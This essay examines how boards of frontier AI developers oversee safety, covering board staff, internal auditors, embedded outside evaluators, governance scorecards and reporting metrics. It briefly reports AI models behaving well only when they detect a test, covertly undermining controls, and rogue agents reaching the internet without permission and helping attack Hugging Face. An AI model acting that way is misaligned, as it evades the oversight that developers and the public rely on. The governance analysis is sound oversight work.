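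The incident analyst could spend about 22 hours on each of the 80 testing incidents that California alleges at OpenAI, even if they all happened in one year. The committee's members could also use their own time better. Each has roughly 118 hours a year, and nine model reviews would take 54 of them. Spending half an hour each month reading a staff report and an hour meeting privately with the staff would take another 18, leaving 46 hours for visits and emergencies.

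An office like this could become a second management. If engineers start asking it to approve their plans, managers can later blame it for the result, and it will lose the detachment that made it useful. Its staff should ask questions and report the answers, but should have no power to approve a test or redesign a safeguard. If they think a test should stop, they can alert the chair and the person the board has authorised to stop it. The staff could also capture the committee, since directors who had depended on managers for information would now depend on five analysts. The committee could limit this by hearing the managers' reply before it acts and by rotating the head of the office every few years.

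### An internal auditor for AI safety

The office would be too small to check systematically whether the company's safety process works. Large companies often give that job to internal auditors, employees who evaluate how the company manages its risks and report to the board. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Jonas Schuett argues that AI developers should do the same. He uses the Three Lines Model, which many listed companies follow. The people who build and sell products form the first line and manage the risks of their own work. Specialists in the second line, such as a risk team, support and challenge them. Internal auditors form the third line, separate from the other two, and tell the directors how far to trust what those lines report.

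For instance, a chief risk officer might report that a model is below a danger threshold, and an auditor might then tell the board that the method behind the result is flawed. Schuett gives several reasons to expect such flaws. Developers may not test for an ability at all, laboratory tests may be a poor guide to real-world behaviour, and the people who run a test during training may be the ones who want to release the model. A model might also behave well only because it has detected the test. Auditors could examine how the company chooses its tests, sit in on discussions of the results, and try to predict later results from early ones. They could also interview staff to find out whether the company follows its safety framework in substance or only meets its formal requirements.

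Schuett's auditors would also be a contact point for whistleblowers. An engineer could take a concern to someone independent of management but still inside the company, so sensitive information would not have to leave it. This would address the problem Boeing's inspectors had, provided employees believed the auditors were independent.

In other industries, studies link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but companies that invest in auditors may be better run anyway. Schuett concedes that auditors add friction, and thinks an audit might have delayed GPT-4 by weeks or months beyond the six months OpenAI spent on safety work before releasing it. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent. Few people know both auditing and frontier AI, and there is no established method for such an audit. Schuett recommends that companies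 train some auditors in AI and some AI specialists in auditing.

Using public information from 2024, Schuett found no sign of an internal audit function at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. He also found no board risk committees, though Anthropic now has one. Public sources do not make clear which developers have since appointed internal auditors to examine AI safety. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has internal auditors, as most large listed companies do, but an audit department can work only on accounts and financial controls and never examine a model evaluation.

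### Outside evaluators move in

Developers have acted faster on outside evaluation. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to hosting them. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, with "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

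The White House accord followed on 29 September. It asks for both an external evaluator and a board committee, which could give directors better information and make somebody responsible for using it. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that because the accord is voluntary, companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they study and what they publish.

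More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations had already called for a higher standard in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have no other significant business with the company, the same access as the company's senior risk assessors, and protection from retaliation, including secure funding. They also ask for "prompt and unfiltered communication" with company boards.

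Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in carrying out its pledge. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving METR staff employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six of them have company computers, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes a three-tier system in which other evaluators get less access.

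OpenAI announced its first four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them published their own terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares the main arrangements at both companies.

| Evaluator and host | Work | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
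| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No prior approval; Anthropic can remove limited categories, such as customer data, and METR can object publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Narrow reviews | Needs Anthropic's permission |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models covertly undermine controls | Two public reports; OpenAI can remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
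| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | Will share its conclusions with the public |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then a test of its monitors | Not clear from press coverage |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Watching and debugging training by studying models' internal workings | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

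In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but concludes that the terms do not meet Altman's pledge. Apollo's staff can speak only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. They cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

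The restrictions on conversations matter because of the dismissals in October. OpenAI said it had fired the three safety employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes that. Whoever is right, employees who saw this happen may hesitate to talk to Apollo, even with permission.

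The pilots are also short. Transluce's six-week pilot is shorter than the median gap of 49 days between OpenAI's recent full-size releases, and Apollo's four-month pilot would cover two or three. After the pilots end, the evaluators will not be there to notice if someone weakens a safeguard.

A different problem is that Anthropic directly pays another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, for its work. According to Tom's Guide, the two companies already run a joint business group, which conflicts with the condition in the open letter. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. METR is less exposed to financial pressure because it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its August funding update.

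### Do the evaluators report to the board?

CNBC noted in October that the reporting structure was still unsettled. Later coverage of the two programmes describes what evaluators may publish and whom they may interview, but does not mention them reporting directly to the directors. OpenAI's announcement includes rules on oversight and disputes, which may allow for this. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents the assessments as support for its commitments under the accord. If so, its board committee should at least receive the finished reports. Both companies already have a safety committee that could receive them.

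An evaluator's finished report may reach the directors too late. If an Apollo researcher saw agents reach the internet without permission in the second week of the project, the directors would need to hear about it that day, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. The safety committee could give each evaluator the chair's telephone number and hold a private session with them every month, which would take each member about 12 hours a year. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but unlike a bank, Anthropic can presumably end the visit. It would therefore be better for the safety committee, rather than management, to decide whether an evaluator stays.

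Evaluators also need to influence decisions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if they carry little weight in a company's choices. A board could give them weight in advance by ruling that the company cannot release a model until every serious finding from an evaluator has a written reply that the committee has accepted.

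### Responsibility and false comfort

When a safety team, internal auditors, outside evaluators and board staff all check the same model, each can assume that another has covered the hardest question. Silicon Valley Bank's directors and managers both relied on a programme that consultants had helped to design. Anthropic wrote in its Accenture announcement that it remains responsible for the safety of its models. That is the right principle, but a director cannot tell from it who should have caught a particular error. The board staff could keep a one-page list of the main dangers, with the name of the person responsible for each and the date someone independent last checked it, so that any director could easily spot a blank entry.

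Clean reports can also reassure directors more than they should. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous flaw, and an evaluator would find such a flaw 70% of the time and never raise a false alarm. A clean report lowers the chance of a flaw to about 3%. If the evaluator's agreed scope covers only half of the places a flaw might be, it falls only to about 7%. A second clean report could lower the 3% to 1%, but only if the two evaluators' misses are independent. Evaluators who rely on the same company data and approved interviews may well miss the same flaws.

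Apollo negotiated the right to explain publicly what it could not examine, and every safety committee should insist that each report include such an explanation. Common standards would help directors compare these explanations. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a standards body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, but plan to do so without government oversight. The companies being evaluated would then have considerable influence over what counts as a thorough evaluation.

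## Scorecards: how the quality of board oversight is judged

Outside evaluators can test a model, but someone also has to judge the directors who read the results. At most large companies, the directors judge themselves through a board evaluation, which is a periodic review of how well the board works.

### Directors reviewing themselves

The New York Stock Exchange requires boards to evaluate themselves at least once a year and determine whether they and their committees are "functioning effectively", according to Venable's *Annual Board Self-Evaluations* (2018). *Assessing Board Performance* traces the rule to 2002, after the scandals at Enron, WorldCom and Tyco. The exchange does not specify what an evaluation should cover, and the company's general counsel often runs it, according to *How Boards Can Self Evaluate*. General counsels usually report to the chief executive, so a director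 who thinks the chief executive is hiding something may have to tell the chief executive's subordinate.

The NYSE's rule requiring boards to evaluate themselves does not apply to the leading American AI developers. Nasdaq has no equivalent, according to Venable, and Anthropic (2026) chose to list there. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia also trade on Nasdaq, and OpenAI has not listed its shares. If Anthropic had listed on the NYSE, its board would have had to evaluate itself even as a controlled company, because the NYSE (2026) exempts such companies from only three governance rules, and self-evaluation is not one of them. Many Nasdaq companies evaluate their boards voluntarily.

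Evaluations usually ask whether the board carried out its specific duties, according to Corporate Counsel Business Journal's *Key Issues In Board Self-Evaluations*. Spencer Stuart's sample questions (2025) include whether directors keep up with emerging risks and whether they have "a clear and unbiased fact base" about the company's performance. The second question matters most for oversight, but directors are badly placed to answer it. Silicon Valley Bank's full board could honestly have said yes while the bank was exceeding a limit on interest rate risk that nobody had mentioned to them. Spencer Stuart also concedes that a review of the whole board can produce results that are too general. Lawyers writing on Mondaq call the yearly exercise "sometimes numbingly repetitive".

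The UK Corporate Governance Code calls for an annual review of the board, its committees, the chair and each director, although companies may depart from the Code if they explain why. Companies in the FTSE 350, an index of large British companies, should use an outside reviewer at least every three years and disclose any other connections the reviewer has with the company or its directors. An outsider can interview directors separately and notice when their answers conflict. But the board hires the reviewer, and shareholders see only what the company chooses to publish about the findings.

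Researchers know little about whether either kind of review prevents failures, largely because boards keep the results private. Reviews run by lawyers tend to focus on the board's make-up, procedures and compliance with good practice, according to *How Boards Can Self Evaluate*. A board could do well on all of these without hearing the most important warning. When bank examiners apply the Federal Reserve's five attributes of an effective board, they at least do not rely on directors' opinions of themselves.

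### Scores for published policies

Outsiders who cannot attend board meetings can still read a company's published commitments. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI graded twelve developers against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They released the study in December 2025 and later revised it. One researcher scored the governance criteria and two others reviewed the scores. A framework scores 0% if it does not mention a practice, 10% if it barely acknowledges the practice, and 90% if it covers the practice comprehensively.

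One criterion is whether the board has a committee that oversees all decisions involving risk, and another covers oversight bodies outside the board. The combined score is the average of the two.

| Developer | Board committee | Body outside the board | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 45% |
| Naver | 90% | 0% | 45% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 0% | 5% |
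| Magic | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Nvidia, xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or below for a board committee. OpenAI scored 90% because its framework lets the Safety and Security Committee review decisions and demand reports, and lets the board reverse a decision. Anthropic's framework gave the board reports and a vote on policy changes but named no risk committee.

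These scores are based on what companies publish rather than on their conduct. Naver, a South Korean internet company, received the same score as OpenAI because it wrote that its board or risk management committee makes the final decisions. Amazon, Meta and Nvidia scored zero because their frameworks give the board no role, although each must have an audit committee as a listed company. Stelling and colleagues also note that xAI broke a commitment to share evaluation results when it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. They acknowledge that they may underrate a careful company that publishes little and overrate a careless one that promises a lot.

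The overall scores, which run from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, are even weaker evidence about boards. The study gives the board committee criterion 2.5% of the total weight, so OpenAI's committee contributed about two of the company's 33 points. SaferAI also helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework that came third, a conflict of interest that the study discloses.

Several scores are out of date. Anthropic's 25% is for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. The company has since replaced that policy and disclosed a safety and risk committee in its prospectus, but under the study's rules a committee counts only if the framework mentions it. Anthropic's 75% for its trust predates version 3, which gave the trustees a vote on some Risk Reports. Version 3 also removed the promise to pause unilaterally, so the company's 50% for its pause policy would probably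 fall. OpenAI's 90% for its committee predates the October 2025 restructuring agreements, which spelled out the committee's power to halt releases.

The method is better at showing what developers have not tried. A company that adopted the best governance terms found among the twelve would score 75% on governance, compared with a median of 20%. That gap is wider than for any other part of risk management. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers have not borrowed mature governance practices available from other industries, whereas good ways to measure AI risk may not exist yet. Because the scoring method stays fixed, it also shows when companies weaken their commitments. Google DeepMind and xAI both lost marks when they replaced firm commitments with phrases such as "may".

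### Checking promises one by one

Not For Private Gain compared each of the 20 commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general with public evidence of what the company had done, and gave its verdicts in September 2026.

| Verdict | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The committee can halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | OpenAI's leaders meet the attorneys general regularly |
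| Partially compliant | 1 | OpenAI reduces risks to teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | The company gives the nonprofit adequate staff and resources |
| Uncertain | 1 | Independent directors fill three committees of the company's board |
| To be determined | 2 | OpenAI publishes an annual report on its mission |

This assesses conduct more directly than scoring a policy document does. For instance, the coalition concluded from Zico Kolter's testimony about two delayed models that the committee really can halt releases. But nine of the 20 verdicts are "presumed compliant" or "uncertain", mostly because outsiders cannot see the evidence. For example, there is no public information on how often OpenAI's leaders meet the attorneys general.

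The coalition treats missing evidence inconsistently. Both contracts are private, yet it presumes that OpenAI is honouring the committee's approval right and suspects that the company gives the nonprofit too few resources. The committee has no known staff, which is some reason for suspicion, but "unknown" would have been the more consistent verdict for both. The coalition's members also campaign on the restructuring, so the reasons behind each verdict are worth checking.

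Both deadlines have since passed. Paul Christiano's appointment met the requirement for a second director who serves only the nonprofit, while the annual report appears to be overdue. A list of separate promises is easy to update as each deadline passes. But it cannot be used to rank OpenAI against Anthropic, which made no such agreement, and a company can comply fully with weak promises.

### What Europe's code asks of a board

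The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most advanced models, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that it goes "far beyond current industry practices".

The chapter asks a developer to divide responsibility for severe risks into four parts. A large developer satisfies this part of the code if it assigns all four, as appropriate to its risks.

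1. It gives oversight to a specific board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or to a suitable independent body.
2. It makes the executives who run research or products responsible for managing the risks their work creates.
3. It assigns at least one other executive, with no responsibility for research or products, to monitor how the company manages those risks.
4. It appoints someone, such as a head of internal audit, to tell the board or independent body whether the system is adequate.

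The company's governing body must also monitor whether the people in these jobs have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The lack of staff at OpenAI's committee is therefore relevant to both the code and the California agreement. But these terms set no minimum hours or headcount and do not require that the committee be able to stop a release, so a developer could meet much of them by assigning responsibilities on paper.

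Other terms deal with behaviour. The chapter's signs of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and reporting channels that people actually use. Developers must also keep a record of their key risk decisions and show it to the EU's AI Office on request. A regulator could use that record to see when directors became involved.

### Five measures of conduct

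A company could publish figures on what its safety committee does. Each of the five measures below has an obvious weakness, so someone other than management needs to check each one.

| Measure | How a company could game it | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Days from incident to board notice | Start the clock late, or classify incidents as too minor to report | Embedded evaluators or board staff with access to incident records |
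| Share of launches reviewed before a decision | Define "launch" narrowly, or hold the review after managers have settled on a date | An outside auditor comparing minutes with release records |
| Requests that changed a decision | Put an easy flaw in a proposal for directors to find | An evaluator who sees the proposal before and after |
| Directors' hours and the committee's staff | Count travel and ceremonies, or lend staff who still answer to managers | An auditor with calendars, payroll and reporting lines |
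| Dissents received | Discourage serious objections, or collect trivial ones | An outside firm that surveys staff anonymously |

**Days to notice.** Suppose the chair of OpenAI's committee first heard about the rogue agents on 20 July 2026, the day the company established their role in the attack on Hugging Face. The delay would be zero days counted from that discovery, nine from the start of the attack, 23 from the alert of 27 June and 55 from the sighting of forbidden internet access in late May. The European code has a similar problem, because its five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach to regulators starts only when developers learn that their model was involved. A company should therefore publish the delay from the first recorded warning as well as from the discovery.

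A measure of how quickly managers report incidents to the board also has to count the incidents they never report. If managers told directors about 27 of 80 incidents within a day and never reported the other 53, the median delay for reported incidents would be at most one day. Counting all 80 would show that the board never learned of most incidents.

**Launches reviewed.** OpenAI released nine full-size models in just over eleven months, but had 16 launch dates if smaller and specialised versions count. A committee that reviewed only the nine could report that it had reviewed 100% of launches or 56%, depending on which count it used. The company should set the list of launches in advance and include models that only staff use, since an unreleased model drove most of the attack on Hugging Face.

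One measure of oversight is how often directors change what managers propose. Managers should file their proposal before the directors see it, so that an evaluator can compare it with the final decision and judge whether a change, such as an added safeguard or a two-week delay, mattered. Setting a target for the number of changes would be a mistake, because directors would look for something to change. A low count can mean that managers fix problems before the meeting, but a long run of launches with no changes is still informative. If one launch in ten needs a change, an attentive committee would find nothing to change in 16 launches about 19% of the time, but in 30 launches only about 4% of the time.

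**Hours and staff.** These figures show whether oversight is feasible, but they don't measure its quality. The tax return of OpenAI's nonprofit gives only rough weekly hours for directors, and it appears long after the year ends. The hours directors spend with evaluators or employees without managers present would reveal more than a total. The most important fact about the board's staff is who can dismiss them.

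**Dissents.** If no employees dissent, they may agree or they may be afraid to object. Suppose two of a company's 200 safety employees send objections to the committee in a year, and an anonymous survey finds that another 60 had a serious concern they did not raise. The committee would have heard from about one in 31 worried employees. The company should also publish how many objections it answered and whether the employees who raised them still work there.

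### When nothing goes wrong

A clean record is weak evidence of good oversight because disasters are so rare. Suppose good oversight cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%. The chance of getting through ten years without one is then about 90% with a good board and about 82% with a poor one. Someone who initially gave a board a 50% chance of being good should raise that to only about 53% after ten years without a disaster. Frontier models also change so much in ten years that the early part of the record would hardly apply.

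Insurers often provide an outside opinion on rare risks, because they charge more when a company looks careless, but they may be of little help with frontier AI. Anthropic told investors that the damage from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

Near misses happen more often than serious incidents. The European code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, and it asks developers to report patterns in near misses when these are connected to a serious incident. If a company has 80 testing incidents in a year, outsiders with access can learn a lot about how quickly it passes on warnings, even if no one is harmed. But incident counts are a poor way to compare companies, because a company that looks harder will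 find more. Nobody has shown that a board that handles small incidents well would also handle a catastrophe well.

Drills can test the reporting system before an incident occurs. Nvidia promises regular safety drills in its framework, and Stelling and colleagues gave the framework their highest mark for emergency procedures. An embedded evaluator could plant a realistic alert on a Saturday, tell only the committee's chair, and time how long it takes someone to telephone. Managers should not know the date, because they could warn the staff on duty. A drill can also test a director's judgement. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) gives investors a harder test, which is whether the authority to pause a release survives a missed revenue target. No drill can fully reproduce that pressure, so the first real evidence may come when a company has a bad quarter.
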